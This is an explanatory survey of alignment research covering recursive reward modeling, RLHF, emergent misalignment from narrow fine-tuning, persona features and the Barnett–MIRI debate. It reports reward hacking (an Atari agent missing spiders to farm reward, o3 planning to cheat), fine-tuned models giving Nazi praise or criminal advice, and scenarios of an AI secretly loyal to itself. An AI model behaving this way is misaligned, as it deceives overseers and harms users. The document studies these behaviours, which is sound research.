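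Leike described the steps in more detail in an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). His example was an agent that designs a computer chip too complicated for even an expert to check. The expert can still list what matters, such as speed and heat, and assign a helper to each. If a report on heat is also too hard to judge, the expert breaks that job down further. Training starts with the tasks at the bottom, which a person can judge directly, and moves up. Finally, one reward model learns to predict what the whole tree of people and helpers would conclude, so nobody has to consult the tree about everything the agent does.

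Leike expected experts to choose these breakdowns by hand at first, so people would still write part of the objective. Leike and colleagues warned that if a breakdown omits some aspect of the task, the agent may push that aspect in any direction. For instance, all of the novel's helpers might approve of a book the agent had copied. The researchers suggested training one agent to propose breakdowns and another to point out what they leave out.

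"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" compares the argument for the safety of recursive reward modeling to a proof by induction. The user can judge the work of the first agent, A₁, directly, so A₁ is aligned. If Aₖ₋₁ is aligned, the user can rely on its help to train an aligned Aₖ. Every agent in the series is therefore aligned.

The trouble is that no trained agent is perfectly aligned, so each step may pass on some error. Leike and colleagues left open whether these errors accumulate. Some invented numbers show how much depends on the answer. Suppose training each agent adds 2 percentage points of error to whatever it picks up from the agent below:

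| Error picked up from the agent below | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | A₄ | A₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of it | 2% | 3% | 3.5% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| All of it | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| Twice as much | 2% | 6% | 14% | 30% | 62% |

In the top row, the error stays below 4% regardless of the number of agents. Leike and colleagues suggested achieving this by using several helpers at once or by training agents to look for mistakes. Leike told the Future of Life Institute in 2019 that his team had done little work on this question and that the recursion was still only an idea. It was awkward to test because the task had to be too hard for a person to judge but easy enough for the AI systems of the day.

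### Five challenges and a frozen reward model

Leike and colleagues listed five challenges, along with approaches that might help.

| Challenge | What could go wrong | Some suggested approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | The objective takes more human judgments than anyone can afford | Learn from existing films and text; accept feedback in ordinary language |
| Feedback distribution | The reward model has to score situations that nobody has judged | Keep collecting feedback during training; estimate the reward model's uncertainty |
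| Reward hacking | The agent exploits errors in the reward model, or tampers with the process that computes the reward | Keep collecting feedback; train agents to search for loopholes |
| Unacceptable outcomes | A cooking robot uses a poisonous ingredient | Judge hypothetical cases in advance; block some actions outright |
| Reward-result gap | The reward is right, but the trained agent still misbehaves | Train on deliberately difficult cases; estimate uncertainty |

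"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" described exploitable errors in the reward model as "possibly the greatest weakness" of the approach. Its main example came from Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on nine Atari games. The agents first imitated an expert game tester, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of clips. A program that knew the true score usually made the comparisons. In seven of the games, these agents did better than agents trained by imitation alone.

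Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run for each game, froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse. Its predicted reward rose during training while its game score collapsed. In Hero, which awards points for shooting spiders, Leike said the agent learned to stand close to a spider, fire and turn away so that the shot missed. The reward model predicted a hit, so the agent could collect the reward repeatedly without killing the spider.

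The 2017 Pong agent had failed in a similar way, but its reward model had been trained only on beginners' play. These reward models had been trained throughout a successful run, so each was good enough to train one agent but not necessarily the next. This is probably because new comparisons had corrected the reward model in the situations the original agent reached, and the new agent reached different ones. Engineers can upgrade the learning algorithm, as Leike and colleagues hoped, but they can't rely on an old reward model to supervise the new agent.

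When the comparisons continued throughout training, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops of this kind. They concluded that continued feedback is effective at preventing reward hacking in Atari games. But this method corrects agents only after they misbehave, so it doesn't help when the first mistake causes serious harm.

People's answers gave clearly worse results than the program's in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and this trapped agents in repetitive, useless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge they also marked the agent down for dying, although dying doesn't lower the game's score.

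### When the reward is right and the behaviour is wrong

The existence proof concerns an agent that maximizes its reward perfectly, but training isn't guaranteed to produce one. Leike and colleagues called the resulting mismatch the reward-result gap. They defined it as the difference between the reward model and the reward function the agent seems to be pursuing, which is the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its behaviour.

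Most of the causes they list are ordinary training failures. Rewards may be too rare to learn from, training may stall, or the agent may never try the best action. For example, a cleaning robot with a flawless reward function might never discover the cupboard where the owner keeps the vacuum cleaner, and keep using a cloth that only moves the dust around.

The definition is hard to use, though. Ng and Russell had found in 2000 that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so an observer can't measure the gap without further assumptions about the agent. In 2019, Leike also discussed "mesa-optimizers", trained systems that come to pursue an objective of their own. He considered them an open question and wanted a demonstration of how one could arise.

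### Whose intentions, and how new was the plan?

The agenda covers one agent and one user. Leike and colleagues left out the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow, how to combine different people's preferences, and when an agent should disobey. They acknowledged that these questions matter, but thought their method would work with any answers, given enough feedback.

Wei Dai, a frequent writer on alignment, questioned this boundary in the comments on Vika's (2018) announcement, *New safety research agenda*. He argued that people judge sensibly only in a limited range of situations, and that a powerful AI could quickly take its user outside that range. He imagined a user whose preferences are reliable in familiar cases and partly random elsewhere. An agent that faithfully pursues the random part would count as aligned by a simple definition, but hardly anyone would want it.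 Leike agreed that the problem was important and said his team was thinking about it, but he considered it outside the paper's scope. He thought the hardest technical part was aligning one agent with one user. Wei Dai replied that it is difficult to define that part without saying what to do about unreliable users.

Wei Dai had also asked whether the plan was just a version of Christiano's "iterated amplification". In that method, a person works with copies of an AI to do better than the AI could alone, engineers train a new AI to match the result, and the cycle repeats. Leike wasn't entirely sure. His team had understood amplification as imitating how an expert reasons, for instance by splitting "How many pineapples are there in Denmark?" into questions about population and appetite. Recursive reward modeling splits up only the judging and lets the agent find its own way to do the task.

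Christiano replied that recursive reward modeling fits his framework, and the paper calls it an instance of iterated amplification. He understood that the DeepMind team had reached it mostly independently, but Wei Dai pointed out that an earlier post by Christiano had already proposed applying reward modeling recursively. Dai was pleased that the idea would get more resources, but disappointed that DeepMind probably wasn't developing a separate one. His disappointment seems reasonable, because two groups working on different ideas are a better safeguard than two working on the same one.

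In the same discussion, Leike explained how the recursion could handle claims that are hard to check. One agent proposes a plan, another names its biggest weakness, and the person judges only whether that weakness is real and how serious it is. If an agent claims that no route exists through a network, the critic tries to produce one, which the person can check by following it. Christiano called the analogy with complexity theory loose, because real agents don't find the best move at each step. If a route exists and the critic misses it, the person will accept a false claim.

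### The assumptions in 2025 and 2026

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to one step of the recursion. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and some participants had help from an AI fact-checker that searched the web. Across 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3%.

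The researchers then varied what the fact-checker showed people on those 280 sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, the only significant improvement from any form of help. When people also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they did better if it was right and worse than unaided people if it was wrong. Leike and colleagues had hoped that an explanation would make a yes-or-no answer easier to judge, but here an explanation with a verdict also made wrong answers more convincing.

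Using the AI's verdict when it was confident, and otherwise a majority vote of raters who had seen the evidence, gave 91.3%, better than people or AI alone. After the raters had more practice, showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence together reduced their accuracy. Jain and colleagues took their correct answers from careful human raters, so the experiment doesn't test whether people can supervise a system on questions that no person can settle.

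Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *Confirmation bias*. They told people that a version of GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and tested two simple ways of helping them judge its answers. Neither helped overall, although reading arguments for both sides improved accuracy when the model was wrong. In another study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

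Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model had beaten both the model and unaided people. They suspect that some participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. A team that works this way can beat its AI even if the person is bad at spotting the AI's mistakes. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and a person knows the answers to a random fifth of the questions. Together they get 20% + 80% × 75% = 80%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, they get 96%, so the person's contribution shrinks from five percentage points to one.

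These results are consistent with the claim that judging work is easier than producing it, but they show that judging can still be too hard to do reliably. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike extended the claim to academic research, including alignment research. Leike (2026) wrote on X in April that most alignment research takes "research taste" to evaluate, and that people can give only weak supervision on the fuzzier problems. *Can we safely automate alignment research* makes a similar point about conceptual work, which people can often test only by thinking about it.

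Researchers have made some progress on tasks that are too hard for any individual expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a way to estimate an AI's accuracy using people who can only rule answers out, as a heart specialist might rule out heart disease without knowing what is wrong with the patient. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), nobody has documented a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

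The evidence on learning intentions is more favourable but less precise. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which its author presents as a set of intuitions, reports that more capable models also follow their written specifications better, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Leike and colleagues had assumed only that intentions could be learned with "sufficiently high accuracy", and how much accuracy is sufficient depends on what the system can do. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike set a more modest goal than aligning a superintelligence directly. He proposed building a model as good as people at alignment research and having it continue the work. People would still have to judge whether the model's research was good.

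## Language models: values picked up from human text

The Atari agents of 2017 and 2018 started out knowing nothing about people and learned what people wanted from a few thousand comparisons and sometimes an expert's demonstrations. A language model, by contrast, has already learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing before anyone rates its answers, and much of it is about what people want, admire and forbid. Engineers introduced this first stage of training, called pretraining, to make models good at language, not to give them values.

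### Predicting the next word

During pretraining, the model receives the start of a document and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Training then reduces this loss:

loss = −Σ log ρ(xₖ | x₀ … xₖ₋₁)

Here xₖ is the word at position k, and ρ (rho) is the probability the model gave it, based on the words before it. Suppose a story reads "Nina found a wallet on the train, so she handed it to the guard." The word "handed" adds 0.51 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 60%, but 4.6 if the model gave it only 1%.

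A model that has learned what decent people do with lost wallets will predict this sentence better than one that hasn't, even though the formula doesn't mention honesty. The model also has to learn how thieves behave, because in a crime novel Nina may slip the wallet into her bag, and the earlier pages will contain clues about her character.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. The pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had David weigh friendship against ambition and then write a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues point out that writing this requires modeling what both characters believe and want. They use the term "personas" for the characters a language model learns to voice, including real people, fictional people and AI systems.

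Pretraining therefore teaches a model many people's norms and how to write as any of those people, but it doesn't determine whose norms the model will follow when someone asks it for help.

Language models also pick up norms mostly from whoever wrote most of their training text. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026), Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues describe tests they ran in 2021 on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3, before much further training had changed its behaviour. More than 93% of the model's training data was in English. The researchers asked it to summarize laws, speeches and philosophy from different cultures, and the summaries often replaced the values of the original. One summary presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and another turned a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into a call for immigration control. Summaries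 of United Nations documents kept the original values better, perhaps because committees had already written those documents to suit many countries. The study is exploratory and interprets a small number of texts, so it doesn't measure how often such shifts happened.

### What earlier researchers expected of imitation

Alignment researchers had discussed imitation before, mostly as a limited or safer alternative to optimization. Christiano objected in 2015 that even a perfect imitator would do no better than the person it copied, though his iterated amplification later relied on imitation. Taylor and colleagues wanted to use imitation to aid oversight, and Ibarz and colleagues used it only to give their Atari agents a good start.

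All of these require someone to obtain a record of the behaviour to be copied. Very few people expected existing text, written for other purposes, to supply so much of that record. I. J. Good probably came closest in 1982, with his machine that would learn ethics partly from discussions of it. Leike and colleagues also came close in 2018, when they suggested that existing films and text could reduce the need for human judgments. But they kept the policy separate from the reward model, whereas in a language model the text shapes the policy itself.

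### Reward models for text

In 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the 2017 method to language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, they used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. They argued that reward learning had to work on language because people use language to express complicated values.

People read the start of a passage and four possible continuations, then picked the best one. A reward model learned to predict their choices, using the 2017 formula extended from two options to four. Ziegler and colleagues built the reward model from the language model, so it also started with what the language model had learned in pretraining, which may be why it needed so few labels. After training with 5,000 comparisons, the language model wrote "positive and happy" continuations that people preferred to the original model's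 88% of the time.

They didn't simply train the policy to maximize the predicted reward. They maximized

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π, ρ)

Here π is the policy being trained, ρ is the pretrained model it started from, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. KL(π, ρ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as the policy produces text to which the pretrained model gives low probability. The number β (beta) sets the size of the penalty and is different from the beta that measured how reliably people choose.

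The policy that maximizes this objective has a simple form:

π(y|x) is proportional to ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The best policy is the pretrained model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. Suppose a prompt has only three possible continuations. A plain one scores 0, a cheerful one scores 1, and gibberish scores 3 because of an error in the reward model.

| Policy | Plain | Cheerful | Gibberish |
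|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 54.9% | 45.1% | 0.02% |
| Best policy, β = 0.2 | 4.7% | 78.1% | 17.2% |
| Best policy, β = 0.1 | almost 0% | 0.02% | 99.98% |

With a strong penalty, the policy still mostly writes what a person might have written, but more cheerfully, while a weak penalty lets it exploit the reward model's mistake. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty in a test that used an automatic sentiment score as the reward, the model similarly produced strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily".

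The penalty therefore keeps the model's continuations coherent and on topic, as well as protecting the reward model from unfamiliar inputs. Ziegler and colleagues relied on it for this when they asked people to judge only the style of the continuations. Part of what they wanted from the model came from its imitation of human text rather than from the instructions or the ratings.

The KL penalty, which keeps a fine-tuned model close to its pretrained version, resembles the quantilizer that Jessica Taylor had proposed, which picks at random from the best actions in some trusted distribution. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.2, the best policy makes no response more than e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the pretrained model did. The quantilizer lacked a distribution that was both useful and safe on average. Pretraining supplied a useful one, but human text contains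 plenty of unsafe material.

### The reversed sign and the copied sentences

A model can stay close to human text and still behave badly. During one training run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also affected the penalty for drifting from the pretrained model, so the text stayed natural. Human raters had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, and with the reward reversed, the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. It had learned to write such text in pretraining, but the reward determined whether it did. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

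The summarizing tasks went wrong less obviously. After the model was trained on 60,000 labels, people preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. But it had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 of each kind and found no unsupported claims in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. People still slightly preferred a program that always copied the first three sentences. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention penalizing copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy.

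Nobody had a precise standard to teach, either. The researchers agreed with one another on the best of four options only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random.

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, returned to the Reddit task with larger models, supervised the labelers more closely, and collected comparisons in batches instead of continuously. People again preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones, this time without the wholesale copying. The researchers also weakened the penalty step by step. The summaries improved at first, but beyond a certain point people liked them less while the reward model's score kept rising.

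*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to ordinary requests, producing InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. They then ranked the model's own answers, which provided the data to train a reward model. Reinforcement learning raised the predicted reward, with a penalty for straying from the version trained on the written answers. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model can't have contained more knowledge than the larger one, but it was better at applying its knowledge to what people asked for.

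### Narrow training, broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of further training, known as fine-tuning, could change a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of that training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which users asked for Python code and the assistant always wrote insecure code, without being asked to and without warning them. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice when answering questions unrelated to programming. They called this "emergent misalignment". *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, recounts the experiment.

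The most informative control also used insecure code, but the users said they wanted it for educational purposes. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. The effect therefore depended on the circumstances in which the assistant wrote the insecure code, not just on the code itself.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Each set contained 6,000 questions. Matching sets with correct answers, used as controls, did not cause misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had the same effect, although a reward carries far less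 information than a written example. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the broad misbehaviour was already represented in the model and easy to bring out.

They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary web text. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The change was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar number of good answers about health reduced them to 0.5%.

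Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Amplifying a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

### How solid is the evidence?

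Measured rates of misalignment depend heavily on how researchers score answers, usually with another AI model as the judge. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored one set of answers under different settings, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but unusual material. The judge marked 5.9% of its coherent answers as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic tastes, and 4.5% after training on toilet humour. Some of the effect may therefore come from any unusual training that weakens a model's earlier habits. Many studies also used about 50 test questions, and some used fewer than 10.

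This criticism is strongest against small effects. It doesn't explain the 62%, or the 40% that Turner and colleagues (2025) reached in 14-billion-parameter models whose answers were 99% coherent. It also doesn't explain why correct answers in the same format had no such effect in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

Dubiński and colleagues found that the reassuring results could also be misleading, because a misaligned model can look safe when a test lacks the right cue. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, with insecure code making up a fifth of the examples. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when they asked it to answer in a template that looked like Python code. Models from the educational control also misbehaved when the questions contained cues from their training.

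### Changing what the text says about AI

Stories that activate a feature didn't necessarily create it. A better test is to train models on different text and compare them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. One model learned from ordinary text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles and film plots, about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

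They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Some of the scenarios came from articles, and the researchers had written documents about situations like those. They had held back the scenarios based on textbooks.

| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
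|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had a large effect, which carried over to questions for which the researchers had written no documents. The evidence that bad stories do harm is weaker. Choosing at random between the two options would score 50%, so 45% and 51% are both near chance, and the textbook questions showed no change. Removing discussion of AI helped more clearly, although the model trained without it may simply have known less about the schemes described in the questions.

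Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same further training on conversations and human-style preferences. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had been trained on good stories still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model that had been trained on extra bad stories now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that earlier exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to suppress in later training.

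Adding the good stories only in the last 1% of pretraining gave nearly the same result after further training (15.2%) as adding them throughout (13.2%). Adding the stories lowered average scores on tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. It also did not protect the models against emergent misalignment, so a few thousand bad examples can override a disposition from pretraining even if it survives ordinary further training.

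The experiment measures which option a small model predicts an AI assistant will choose, not what a capable system would do with real tools. Each model also comes from a single training run, because repeating pretraining was too expensive.

### Training as the selection of a character

Marks and colleagues offer an explanation for much of this evidence. It builds on writing from 2022 and 2023 that described language models as simulators of characters. A pretrained model can voice many characters, and later training makes one of them, the Assistant, the character users normally talk to. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. If the Assistant slips a security hole into someone's program in one of these examples, it is probably not a careful and honest helper.

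An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the model initially assigns a 99.9% probability to the Assistant being an honest programmer and 0.1% to it being a saboteur. An honest programmer leaves a security hole in 1% of answers and a saboteur in 90%. The probability of a saboteur rises to 8% after one insecure answer, 89% after two and 99.9% after three. A saboteur does other harmful things too, so the model's answers change on every subject. If the user had asked for insecure code as a teaching example, both characters would have written it, and the probabilities would have stayed the same. This matches the result of the educational control in its original form.

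The account also fits some odder observations. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model completed the text with a goal of making paperclips. Claude's training probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips, but early alignment writers used paperclip-making AIs in thought experiments that are now part of the text from which models learn what an AI is like. Marks and colleagues therefore favour adding better AI characters to the training data, and see Anthropic's written constitution for Claude as partly serving that purpose.

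Other results fit this account less neatly. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of bad material. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, as a consistent villain might, but others behaved harmfully and described themselves as aligned. Perhaps those others had learned to act like a hypocrite. Dubiński and colleagues' models seemed to have one character for questions that looked like code and another for everything else. But an account is hard to test if it can add a new character to explain each result.

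A prediction made before fine-tuning would be stronger evidence. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions, measured before narrow fine-tuning, partly predicted how badly it would answer them afterwards. This suggests that some of the pattern existed before fine-tuning, though it doesn't show that the pattern was a character.

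### Whose preferences are they?

Early writers imagined that people would give a machine its utility function, whereas *Utility Engineering* (2025) looks for one that language models developed without anybody writing it. The paper tests this by having models choose between outcomes in many scenarios and checking whether one set of utilities can explain the choices. For example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, and a model should value a gamble at its expected utility. The paper reports that the choices of more capable models fit this pattern better. It concludes that models develop value systems of their own, which developers may not be able to steer by correcting outward behaviour alone.

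Consistent choices are weaker evidence of real preferences than they may appear, because a model that voices one character well will also give consistent answers about what that character wants. Gupta and colleagues warn that models' statements often reflect cues in the prompt and incentives from training rather than stable convictions. The same answer could come from an unclear instruction, a role, a habit that training rewarded or a goal. None of this rules out real preferences, but a list of choices can't show whether a model would try to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest.

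In one experiment, Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message saying that a coin toss would decide which of two tasks the model got. One was a probability problem, which it tended to prefer, and the other was a request to help poison a city's water, which it tended to avoid. The message broke off before the result, and the model had to complete it. The tasks have no effect on how a coin lands, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the result that led to the probability problem in 88% of completions and the other result in 1%. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model it came from usually gave the two results about equal chances. Later training had therefore added a preference that affected predictions even where the Assistant wasn't speaking.

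On a sceptical view of what models pick up from text, pretraining supplies knowledge about values, and whatever directs the model's behaviour has to come from somewhere else. A model can predict a kind person's words without sharing that person's values, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. Soares and Fallenstein made the same distinction about goals in 2014, and it became central to the dispute over GPT-4.

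Marks and colleagues describe several ways the model might relate to the Assistant character. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own, so a good Assistant is enough for the system to behave well. At the other, the model has alien goals and plays the Assistant only while that is useful. People often illustrate this idea with a monster called a shoggoth wearing a friendly mask. In between, a simple mechanism might choose among characters, for example by switching to whichever one keeps a user talking. The system could then pursue users' attention even if none of its characters cared about getting it.

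Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles which view is right. They lean towards the one based on characters, because a network can easily fit its later training by reusing a character it learned in pretraining. But networks can also learn to pursue goals without any human text, as programs that mastered chess and Go by playing themselves have done. Developers greatly increased the amount of later training in 2025. Marks and colleagues hadn't found that this made the Assistant's character a worse guide to what their models did, though they thought further increases might.

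## The dispute over whether GPT-4 showed that specifying values is easy

In 2023 anyone could ask GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, whether a plan was acceptable, and usually get a sensible answer. Some people thought this weakened MIRI's case that alignment is hard. MIRI's writers had often illustrated that case with devices that lacked common sense, such as the Outcome Pump, which gets a mother out of a burning building by blowing up the building.

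Matthew Barnett made a narrower argument on LessWrong, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023):

1. MIRI's writers had said it would be hard to obtain an explicit function that rates outcomes and closely matches ordinary human judgment. Barnett called this the "value identification" problem, a term from Arbital.
2. People can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good or bad, and its answers are roughly as good as an ordinary person's. It also tends to do what users mean, even when their literal words say something else.
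3. The answers are there for anyone to read, so a later model that also handles images and other data could serve as the function.
4. This part of alignment therefore looks easier than MIRI's writers had said, and they should be somewhat more optimistic.

Barnett said several times that he was not claiming MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand human values. He also did not claim that GPT-4 cares about those values, and he thought there was little strong evidence either way on how hard it is to make an AI care. He based step 2 on general experience with GPT-4 rather than a measurement, but he offered to bet that AI systems would soon tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do.

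### Knowing, reading out and pursuing

Much of the argument that followed conflated three questions. Suppose the cleaning robot contains a language model. The first question is whether the robot knows that its owner would hate to lose the vase. The second is whether people can get an honest answer about this by asking the robot. The third is whether the robot pursues what the owner wants, by steering around the vase when nobody has asked about it.

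| Question | Barnett | Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system know what people value? | Yes, and MIRI always expected this of a superintelligence | Yes, and this was never the hard part |
| Can people read the values out in a usable form? | Nearly as well as they could by asking an ordinary person, which is real progress | Good answers to everyday dilemmas are far from a target that is safe to optimize |
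| Does the system pursue them? | Unsettled | This is most of the problem, and GPT-4 says little about it |

Barnett's argument depends on the difference between an AI understanding human values and people being able to get that understanding out of it. An AI that understands human values might lie about them or refuse to answer, and then nobody could use it to rate outcomes.

A model can also identify what a user intends without pursuing it. METR found that o3 planned to cheat on a task and then acknowledged that the user hadn't intended this.

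### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He distinguished between getting something into an AI's predictions, which he considered straightforward in theory, and getting it into the AI's preferences. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because it increases how much has to go into the preferences. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might well need them, but the lack of them isn't what stops people from building one.

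Barnett replied that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim Barnett had explicitly disowned. The reply seems fair, since most of Yudkowsky's comment is about whether an AI would know human values. But Yudkowsky's point about preferences limits what follows from Barnett's argument, even if it doesn't refute the argument.

Soares estimated that aiming an AI at any chosen target, even something as simple as diamond, was at least 80% of the problem. He agreed that choosing the right target was also difficult, but didn't think GPT-4 had done much to solve that. In his view, the hard part had always been finding a concept that would still be worth pursuing when a very powerful system optimized for it, not knowing whom to call when someone is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He thought that what people would want from the distant future depends on how they reflect, settle inner conflicts and do philosophy,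 so nobody could simply look up the right concept in a brain or a neural network.

Barnett asked whether ordinary people could identify such a concept. Soares said they couldn't directly, but that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly by pointing the AI at a process of reflection, as in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He didn't think GPT-4's successors could simply replace those people, because small errors in a model's picture of how humans reflect could grow into large differences in the final goal.

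Rob Bensinger, who had worked with Yudkowsky and Soares for ten years, at first thought Barnett's point was about language ability. After Barnett explained the difference between understanding values and having a readable function, Bensinger said he didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the problem.

### Ordinary judgment under strong optimization

An example with invented numbers shows why Soares wanted more than ordinary human judgment. Suppose a judge misjudges one plan in a million, giving a harmful plan a higher score than any good one. Someone who asks the judge about ten plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including a misjudged plan. A machine that searches a billion plans using the same judge will find about 1,000 misjudged ones, and it will choose one of them because they have the highest scores.

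Barnett considered this standard unreasonable and inconsistent with MIRI's earlier writing. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* had described the missing information as the judgments a person would make, all of which a finite brain contains. Yudkowsky had also written that he wasn't asking for perfect alignment, only for an AI that would almost certainly not kill everyone.

Barnett is right about what the function in the essay was supposed to contain. But the Outcome Pump searches all possible futures, so even a function containing only ordinary judgments would have to withstand a very powerful search.

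A reader questioned whether an AI has to search for the plan that its judge scores highest. Image generators can produce convincing faces without searching for the image that scores highest as a face. Similarly, a system that produces typical good plans could work even if its judge had flaws that a maximizer would exploit. On this view, Soares's stricter standard applies only to AIs that search for the highest-scoring plan, and whether people will build such AIs is a separate question.

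### A short pointer to a long list

Barnett's function could also help with the problem of making an AI care about human values. If those values are complex, the AI's goals would have to include a lot of detail. But if a language model can already rate outcomes, the AI's goal could be a short instruction to use the model's ratings of what is good.

One commenter on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* objected that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short as an instruction to ask a language model, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Another replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could be part of the system and share its knowledge. That is an advantage, but it doesn't make the system follow the model's answers.

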